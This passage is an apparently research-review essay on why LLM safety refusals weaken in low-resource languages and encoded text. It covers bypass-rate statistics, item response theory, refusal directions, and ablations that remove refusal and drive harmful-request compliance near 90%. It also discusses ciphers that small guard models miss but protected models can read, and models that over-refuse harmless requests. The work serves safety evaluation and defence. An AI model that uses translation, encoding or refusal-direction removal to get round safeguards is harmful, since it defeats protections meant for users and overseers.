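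Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, whose press release, Welo Data (2026), calls it a leader in multilingual AI training data. The company sells multilingual safety evaluations, so it stands to gain if developers conclude that English safety training is not enough. That is no reason to dismiss the result, and the paper discloses weaknesses that the company's publicity leaves out.

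Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. The company took prompts from five existing test sets, translated them with commercial software and had people check samples. An automated grader judged more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 for each model in each language. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, two African language families, than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Odds are the ratio of unsafe to safe answers, so if 20% of answers were unsafe in the Indo-European group, about 29 to 32% would be unsafe in the other two. Word order made no meaningful difference, and the company attributes the pattern to how much training text each family has.

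Migone is more cautious about that pattern. The language families with high bypass rates also tended to have broken translations, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation software. But the families with the highest bypass rates differed between models, and those differences remained under every statistical control in the study.

The bypass rate also leaves out requests that a model already answers unsafely in English, so it can't show that a model is safer in other languages. It can also show a gap where none exists. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer one time in ten, at random, whatever the language. Out of 1,000 requests, it answers 900 safely in English. It answers 90 of those 900 unsafely in translation, so its bypass rate is 10%. It also gives safe answers to translations of 90 of the 100 requests that it answered unsafely in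 English, but the bypass rate excludes those.

The table shows three invented models whose answers in the two languages are independent of each other. All three have the same bypass rate.

| Invented model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in other language | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer in English | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Equally safe in both | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Safer in the other language | 20% | 10% | 10% |

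Real answers are not independent, because a request that gets an unsafe answer in English is more likely to get one in other languages. Chance therefore produces fewer bypasses than the table shows. Researchers could estimate how many by giving a model the English requests twice and counting how often an unsafe answer follows a safe one. In the joint test, the changes between English and Cantonese cancelled out, but counting only the answers that were safe in English would have suggested that Cantonese was less safe.

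Welo Data's account also compares overall unsafe-response rates, which don't have this problem. The rate rose by 20 to 25 points for the most affected models, but by less than 6 points for models that were already unsafe in every language. So most of the ten models probably have a real gap, but for some it must be far smaller than the bypass rate suggests, since even the lowest bypass rate in the paper is 21.9%.

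Bypass rates are also a poor way to rank models. Migone calculated them with three different rules for selecting the English answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though none of the answers had changed.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model may give an unsafe answer in Bengali because it rarely refuses in any language, because the prompt is hard to refuse, because the model is generally weaker in Bengali, or because that one prompt was badly translated. Researchers at Stanford tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They used MultiJail, the 2023 ChatGPT study's test set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages.

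The researchers tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, each combining one model with one of four settings for how randomly it chooses its words. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded them from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and the researchers counted grades 4 and 5 as safe. Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

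The analysis relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the students are models, the questions are prompts, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

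| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model answers in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | Added difficulty of the language for all prompts |
| τ | Added difficulty of this particular prompt in this language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

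English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. For a model with θ = 2 and a prompt with β = 0.5 and α = 1, the bracket in English is 1.5 and the probability of a safe answer is 0.82. In a language with γ = 0.3, and with δ and τ still at zero, the bracket falls to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77. If the prompt is also unusually hard in that language, with τ = 1.5, the bracket falls to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43. Most of the loss then comes from this prompt's particular difficulty in that language, so a developer should check its translation before retraining the model on the whole language.

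The answers alone can't determine how to divide the difficulty between γ and τ. Adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language would give the same predictions. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages and kept their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have a small τ. If all 40 prompts became harder in Bengali for a shared reason, the method would include that added difficulty in Bengali's γ, as if it applied to the whole language.

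The fitted formula predicted safe answers well, with an AUROC of 0.940. When the researchers left a language out of the fitting, the AUROC for that language was still 0.875. The formula had no data on how that language affects models or prompts, so its predictions must have relied mostly on data from the other languages. The model and the prompt therefore seem to account for much of the variation in safety.

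Models that refused one type of harm also tended to refuse others. In a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind many results, the largest factor was 7.4 times the size of the second. The researchers take this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, which would fit the hypothesis that models learn a general concept of harm. The evidence was weaker on a second test set, XSafety, where the ratio was 3.3, just above the researchers' minimum of 3. A shared mechanism could still work well in some languages and poorly in others.

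### Models that do worst in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe-response rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language. For the eight Grok configurations that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT models often had their highest rates in low-resource languages, as expected.

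The 22 configurations come from far fewer models. Each model was tested in four settings, so Grok's 16 configurations come from about four models and DeepSeek's four come from one. DeepSeek's unsafe-response rate was about 3% overall, so a few answers could determine which language had the highest rate.

On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The researchers argue that the reversal is therefore not limited to Grok on one test set. The change also suggests that whether a model does worst in English depends partly on the prompts.

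The lower unsafe-response rates in other languages could mean that the models didn't understand the prompts. The researchers checked this for Grok by using a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find answers that showed incomprehension, which made up 2.2% of cases. Correcting for them changed the unsafe-response rate by less than 1%, and the English rate stayed 6 to 9 points above that of every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

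The cause of the reversal remains unclear. Both hypotheses about what safeguards learn predict the best results in English, which usually has the most training text and the most safety examples. A possible explanation is the conflict between helpfulness and refusal that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. If developers also train helpfulness mostly in English, a model with weak refusal training may be most likely to comply in English. The fitted values are consistent with this explanation, since Grok's non-reasoning configurations had the lowest general safety in the study, with an average θ of −0.36 against 0.92 for all configurations. But nobody has tested it directly.

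*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested several open models in 60 languages on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and also found that a model's results in English didn't predict how safe it was in other languages. The unsafe-response rates of Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed near or below 1% in every condition, but GPT-OSS refused harmless requests more often than any other model in the comparison.

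### Answers that are safe by accident

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Human annotators labelled the answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. In the translations, most models refused less often and gave more unsafe answers than in English. Where comprehension was low, answers that looked safe came largely from models that had failed to engage with the request. In Yoruba, comprehension limited the models' answers more than their safety training did.

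In the institutes' joint test, a model was asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's biological parent. Its answer was so garbled that the translator could only estimate its meaning, something about a village in the United States and a career as a film star. The answer revealed nothing private about anyone, so it would pass as a success in a simple count of harmful answers. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases during the test.

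Poor comprehension can even increase refusals. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models on long prompts that wrap a harmful request in role-play. Refusals were 27.8 points higher in Bengali than in English for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.1 points higher for Qwen2.5 7B. When the models didn't refuse, their answers in Bengali were also less harmful, scoring 51 and 55 out of 100, compared with 73 for both models in English. The study attributes these results to the models being worse at following a long role-play in other languages, not to their being safer.

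The joint test found the opposite for attempts to override instructions, where protection was weakest outside English. Weak instruction-following could explain both results. A model that loses track of a role-play never reaches the harmful request, so it passes. In many override tests, the model first receives a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and must keep following it when later text contradicts it, so a model that loses track of the rule fails.

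Tokenization also affects the harm scores. The role-play study limited each answer to 768 tokens. Llama 3.1 averages about ten tokens per word in Indian scripts, and at that rate the limit allows only about 75 words. A truncated answer is less specific and receives a lower harm score. Refusals usually come in the first few sentences, so the limit should barely affect them.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) controlled for comprehension by comparing safety only on requests that the model could attempt in every language. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 75 of them were included in the comparison. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each other language, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across the other five. This is better evidence of a refusal problem than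 a test that includes requests the model can't handle, but the sample is small. A model with a true unsafe-response rate of 4% would give no unsafe answers to 75 requests about one time in 20.

The note compares its 9.3% with GPT-4's 79% in 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training narrowed the gap. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two studies used different models and requests.

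The counting method can also change the results substantially. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, the average unsafe-response rate outside English was 10%, but it rose to 45% when the researchers counted a prompt as unsafe if any of the nine languages produced a harmful answer. The higher figure is relevant to attackers, who can try several languages, but it is a poor measure of the risk to someone who uses only one. Chance alone also raises it, since nine independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of an unsafe answer, would produce at least one unsafe answer 61% of the time.

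Refusal rates may depend on the language of retrieved text as well as the language of the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave models harmful requests in English together with a tool that retrieved a web page. Closed-weight models, whose developers don't release them for download, refused 49.1% of the time when the page was in English and 43.2% of the time when it was a translation. With translated pages, 9.0% of all answers mentioned trouble with the language. A test that counted those answers as refusals would underestimate the drop.

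### Errors in translation and judging

In the Stanford study, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, the added difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the largest values. Other prompts had high values despite perfect translations, and the native speakers identified some whose concepts were specific to a culture. Prompts about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, were also more likely to have high values. However, MultiJail covers only ten languages, and translation errors may matter more among the 78 low-resource languages in Migone's study.

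Even a correct translation can change whether a request is acceptable. The joint test asked models to help copy "The Waste Land" by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. An answer that would be unacceptable in another country was therefore legal in Canada.

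Researchers also disagree about which way plain translation biases the results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* treats its machine-translated results as a lower limit because guards did much worse on content adapted to African countries in a test by Abdullahi and colleagues. That test measured guards, and refusal may not follow the same pattern. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared translated requests with localized ones, adapted to their setting. Localization lowered the unsafe-response rate for five of seven leading models on HarmBench and raised it for Apertus 8B and a version of Olmo, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

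The language model that grades the answers may also work less well outside English. In the joint test, the judge model disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The tested model explained what the test required and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it for helping with the test.

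The joint test's headline rates use the human labels, so these errors don't affect them. Migone and the Stanford researchers relied mainly on automated graders. In the Stanford study, two authors checked 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 in 93 to 97% of cases on whether an answer was safe. They had help from native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and used Google Translate for the other languages. Most grades in that study were at either end of the scale, and clear refusals and clear compliance are easier to judge than a warning followed by partial help.

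Translating answers into English before grading them can introduce further errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared harm labels for the same answers before and after translation. For 163 answers to requests in Igbo, the labels matched in 72.4% of cases. Of the 45 mismatches, 31 changed the label in one direction and 14 in the other. This changes the share of answers labelled harmful by about ten percentage points, which is as large as many of the gaps between languages that these studies were designed to measure.

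Repeating each prompt would remove a simpler source of error, which is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The Stanford researchers found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where more prompts received a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Most of the joint test's results come from a single run, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar totals. Inconsistent answers can raise a model's bypass rate without changing its average unsafe-response rate, because a request answered safely in English may get an unsafe answer in another language by chance.

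## Whether models recognise harm in a language but fail to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The difference matters for the concept and coverage hypotheses, because a model could apply a general concept of harm in Khmer but have learned to refuse only in languages with more safety data. It also affects the fix, since a model that already recognises harm in Khmer may only need to be adjusted so that recognition triggers refusal.

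To distinguish failing to recognise harm from recognising it but failing to refuse, researchers examine the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Their results conflict, in some cases for the same model and language. Other researchers have drawn the same distinction inside guards that process encoded text.

### The harmfulness direction

A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through a model and records the residual stream in one layer at the last token of each prompt. Let μ_H be the average vector for the harmful prompts and μ_N the average for the harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1:

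v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

A prompt with vector h(x) then has the harmfulness score s(x) = h(x) · v, its projection on that direction.

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average scores 1.4. A new prompt at (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly closer to the harmless average.

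Several studies compute almost the same vector but call it the refusal direction. In English, models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers evidence that models can represent the two separately. Vectors at the end of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while vectors a few tokens later, after the markers that the chat format adds, clustered by whether the model refused. In a task designed to tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, pushing the model along one had the opposite effect to pushing it along the other.

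### Refusal directions shared between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a refusal direction computed in one language controls refusal in others. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate.

A score alone can't show whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, so the researchers removed the residual stream's component along the direction in one intervention and added to it in another. If refusal depends on the direction, removing the component should make the model refuse less, and adding to it should make the model refuse more.

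Both predictions held. Removing the English direction led models to comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The models therefore seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in all these languages, which could help explain how safety training in one language carries over to another.

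Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, three models complied with 57 to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and less than 10% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The word "universal" in the paper's title therefore applies only to languages in which the models already refuse reliably.

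Wang and colleagues attributed such failures to poor recognition of harm, because harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for four other languages. But weak grouping, at least by this measure, can't fully explain the failures, because Yoruba had a higher score than German (0.32 versus 0.22), yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

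### Harmful prompts with lower scores

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They classed a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Ten of the languages were high-resource and six were low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

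On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. Gemma dropped from 94.5% to 70.3%, Llama from 83.5% to 32.5% and Qwen from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models still refused few harmless requests, about 10% in the low-resource languages, so they were not simply refusing at random.

These figures don't show how often the models gave harmful answers, because GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and was told to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals. A model that didn't understand a request and produced nonsense therefore counted as failing to refuse. The judge also missed some non-refusals. Human annotators checked 600 replies in the low-resource languages and disagreed with the judge on 45. In 32 of those, the judge had reported a refusal that the annotators did not see.

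To test recognition, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from pooled prompts in the ten high-resource languages, then scored prompts in the other languages along it. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the lowest was far above chance. In several cases the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well even though the model refused few of the harmful ones.

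However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

Interventions on the direction supported its link to refusal. In high-resource languages, removing it cut refusal of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. In low-resource languages, adding it restored many refusals, though the models still failed to refuse some requests. This required adding more of it than in high-resource languages, as expected from a downward shift.

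The paper's title suggests that models' recognition of harm is intact and they fail only to act on it. Its conclusion is only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The results support this narrower claim better, since a lower score could also come from weaker recognition.

### Recalibration with a few examples

If the information is present but the scores have shifted, a new threshold should help. Aziz and colleagues built a method around this idea that leaves the model's weights unchanged:

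1. Compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and describe every prompt by its position along the ten axes that these directions span.
2. Fit a simple classifier to those ten numbers, using high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
3. Choose the classifier's threshold on the same examples.
4. While the model answers, add the pooled harmfulness direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and remove it otherwise.

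The last step should make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse many harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues measured this balance by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. A model that refused everything would have a selectivity of zero.

| Selectivity in six low-resource languages | Unmodified model | Classifier fitted to high-resource prompts only | With 64 target-language examples |
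|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Two earlier methods for steering a model's internal vectors, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. Both are weak competitors, since CAST did no better than the unmodified models and AdaSteer did much worse because it made the models refuse 53% of harmless requests. The new method is better judged by its gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models. It raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, and for harmless ones from about 10% to 12.7%.

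Qwen and Gemma improved a lot without the local examples, while Llama got worse until it had them.

About a third of the harmful requests still received no refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these harmless, so better recognition or a better threshold might fix them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them and the method had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. A new threshold can't fix failures that occur after a correct flag. Given how the judge counted replies, some of these may be garbled text, which would mean the cause was the model's poor grasp of the language.

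Aziz and colleagues also tried the method on IndoSafety, which covers formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, and includes harms specific to Indonesia. Refusal of harmful prompts rose by 44 to 74 points, depending on the model, and the classifier missed only about 5% of them. This is good evidence that the method can catch harmful prompts that weren't translated from English. However, the refusal test contained only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure how often the method would wrongly refuse harmless requests about the same subjects.

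### The English refusal signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much worse results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that an assistant should decline. They translated the questions with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the translations. The native speakers then wrote a second, localised version of each question, with the same intent but phrasing that people in their community would use.

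The researchers compared each language's harmful-minus-harmless difference with the English one. They used the differences at full length, without scaling them to 1. If r_en is the English difference and r_ℓ the difference in another language, the retained signal is

R = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

R is 100% if the other language has the same difference as English, and 0% if its difference is perpendicular to the English one. It is negative if harmful prompts in that language score lower than harmless ones on the English direction. The table gives R at layer 16, with the literal version first and the localised version second.

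| Retained signal (%), literal / localised | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Only Swahili in Llama keeps more than 10%, and half of the values are negative. The native speakers who read the models' answers also found Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other three languages. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Llama refused harmful requests about four times as often in Swahili as in Amharic, which fits the difference between 27% and −7%.

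Localising the prompts lowered the retained signal in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three points. Almost all of the overall loss had already occurred in the literal translations, so cultural phrasing can't be its main cause.

Oppong and colleagues also found that the literal and localised differences pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical directions). They took this as a sign that the models understood both versions to mean the same thing. But both differences start from the same harmless average, so they will point in similar directions whenever the two sets of harmful prompts lie closer to each other than to the harmless ones. Two sets of Hausa questions could easily be that close without the model understanding either.

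Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal. Their evidence for understanding is mixed. Native speakers reported repetition, answers in the wrong language and broken Amharic script. The paper presents one of Mistral's Swahili answers as an example of clear understanding, but the accompanying note describes the model's understanding as limited. The models gave only about a 1% probability to any of a list of standard refusal phrases, whether the prompt was literal or localised. That list would miss refusals worded differently or written in an unexpected language. The researchers ran no interventions and describe their evidence as correlational.

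### How far the results fit together

The same scores can give an AUROC above 0.85 and a retained signal below 10%. AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the spread within each group, while the retained signal depends on that gap relative to the gap in English.

Suppose the scores in every group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.

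| Invented example | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 0 |
| Average harmful score | 10 | 1 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Retained signal | 100% | 10% |
| Harmful prompts refused | Almost all | Almost none |

In the low-resource language, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The difference is above zero 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. The threshold of 5 is eight standard deviations above the harmful average, so the model refuses almost nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, it would refuse 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones, so recalibration works in this example even though nine tenths of the signal is gone.

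The example can't explain the negative values. A negative retained signal means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average, so the AUROC on that direction would normally be below 0.5. Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For the literal prompts, Oppong and colleagues found negative values in three of the four combinations of language and model, while Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs well above chance in all four, a conflict that no choice of threshold can resolve.

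The gap between harmful and harmless prompts changed direction as well as shrinking, whereas in the example it only shrinks. Dividing each retained signal by the matching cosine similarity gives the length of the difference in each African language, which is between 28% and 60% of the English length. For Twi in Qwen it is 60%, but the cosine similarity to English is only 0.14, so less than 9% of the signal remains. The harmful and harmless prompts are still well separated, but mostly in a direction very different from the English one.

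Differences in the data may explain much of this. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language, so any difference in topic or style between the two sets carried over. Oppong and colleagues used different datasets of harmless text for English and for the African languages. The harmless Twi text, for example, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences. The vector between their harmful and harmless Twi text therefore reflects both harm and the contrast between questions and text from another source, and that contrast could easily turn the vector away from the English direction.

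The studies also used different layers. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen and layer 10 in Llama. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 for both models, so the choice of layer could matter for Llama but probably explains little for Qwen.

The similarity between refusal directions in different languages can depend heavily on the layer measured. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and tested Qwen2.5 14B. At layer 30, which gave the most effective English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to English at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A researcher who examined only layer 30 could conclude that the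 model had no signal shared with English in either language.

Another difference is that Oppong and colleagues computed the direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages. Pooling may have removed features specific to English from the direction. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing the English one.

Ivanova found that the source language matters most when the model rarely refuses in it. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. A direction computed from Belarusian prompts worked nearly as well as the English one on most languages, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised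 compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The results come from one model. Ivanova checked the translations through related languages such as Russian and Farsi, not with native speakers of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik.

### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors to test what information they contain, and the harmfulness score is one of the simplest probes. A high AUROC shows that two sets of prompts produce different vectors, but not that harm causes the difference. PolyRefuse's harmful prompts come largely from a collection of blunt requests for help with wrongdoing, and its harmless ones are everyday instructions, so a probe could tell them apart by topic, tone or length.

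In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested this by changing the harmless prompts. They trained probes on English vectors and applied them to nine other languages. The easy test took its harmful and harmless prompts from two of PolyRefuse's sources. The hard test took both from XSTest, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Classifying prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy test and 0.53 on the hard one.

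The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The grouping follows the amount of data behind the translation system that the researchers used.

| AUROC of a probe trained on English | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin (average) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi (average) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
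| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. The high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues found for Swahili and Amharic may therefore be due in large part to how the prompts were worded. The signal is still useful for Swahili and Telugu, at 0.79, but at 0.56 for Amharic it is barely better than guessing. This favours the coverage hypothesis for the languages with the least training text, since a general concept of harm should distinguish a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

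Poor translation is an alternative explanation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched almost equally well, but the hard test lowered the AUROC by 0.21 for Telugu, 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain everything. The check is crude for XSTest, though, because some of its harmless prompts rely on English double meanings, such as killing a computer process. A word-for-word translation might turn such a prompt into nonsense or a real threat and still translate back into the original English.

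Tokenization doesn't fully explain the drop either. Qwen's tokenizer uses a little over five tokens per English word for both Hindi and Amharic, yet Hindi loses 0.07 and Amharic 0.42. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of splitting words into many tokens from that of scarce training text.

An English probe's failure in another language can also mislead, because the probe tests only one direction in one layer and the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, fitted separate probes for each language, using harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. They found that harm stayed detectable in languages with a moderate amount of training text, even where models often failed to refuse, but detection fell close to chance in some languages with the least training text.

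Even a probe that detected only harm would not prove that the model uses this information, because it may not affect later layers. Removing a direction from the model's activations tests this more directly, since if refusal drops, something along that direction must have contributed to it. But the direction can carry harm, tone and readiness to refuse at once, so the part that separates harmful from harmless Amharic prompts may not be the part that triggers refusal in English.

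Aziz and colleagues took their scores at the last token, which adds to the doubt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a model's internal vectors at tokens after the end of the request cluster by whether the model refuses. If that applies here, a low score in Amharic may partly reflect that the model is not going to refuse, in which case the score can't explain why it doesn't.

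Adding a direction gives only limited evidence that a model recognises harm, because earlier work in English showed that it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In Ivanova's test, adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful Bashkir requests from 88% to 41%, even though the English and Bashkir directions were almost perpendicular at the layer she used. The model can evidently be made to refuse in Bashkir, whether or not it has recognised the harm.

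None of these studies tested the recalibrated classifier on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If it performs as poorly on such prompts in Amharic as Balani and Panda's probe did, it will flag many harmless requests, and the method will push the model to refuse them.

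## Encoded and disguised text

Encoded English is easier to study than a language such as Khmer or Amharic. A test in one of those languages changes both the language and the script, and researchers who can't read it have trouble checking what a model understood. Encoding changes only the characters, and a program can reverse it exactly. Researchers can also check a general model's comprehension by asking it to write out the original request.

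### When a disguise creates a gap

Models need different skills to read surface encodings, such as look-alike letters or invisible characters, than to read ciphers. With look-alike letters, a model only has to treat each character as the letter it resembles, while with a cipher it has to decode the text.

An encoded request does harm only if the guard passes it, the protected model can read it, and the model then complies. A guard's miss rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how often encoded requests do harm.

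| Invented example: 100 harmful requests | Surface encoding | Cipher, weak protected model | Cipher, strong protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard passes | 20 | 98 | 98 |
| The model can read, of those | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| The model answers, of those | 5 | 1 | 20 |

The guard misses 98% of the cipher requests in both of the last two columns, but this matters much more when the protected model can read the cipher. Operators often choose a small guard because it has to check every message, so it is common for a strong model to be protected by a weaker one. Wei and colleagues warned against this arrangement.

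A guard may pass an encoded request because it can't decode the text, or because it detects the harm but doesn't flag it. The same two possibilities exist for refusal in low-resource languages. Lowering the threshold could help only if the guard detects the harm.

### A guard's verdict beside its internal vectors

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell these two failures apart in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B. They took 100 harmful English requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and encoded each one in 19 ways: 12 ciphers, five surface encodings and two reorderings of words or characters. A short sentence before each encoded request named the encoding but didn't ask the guard to decode it.

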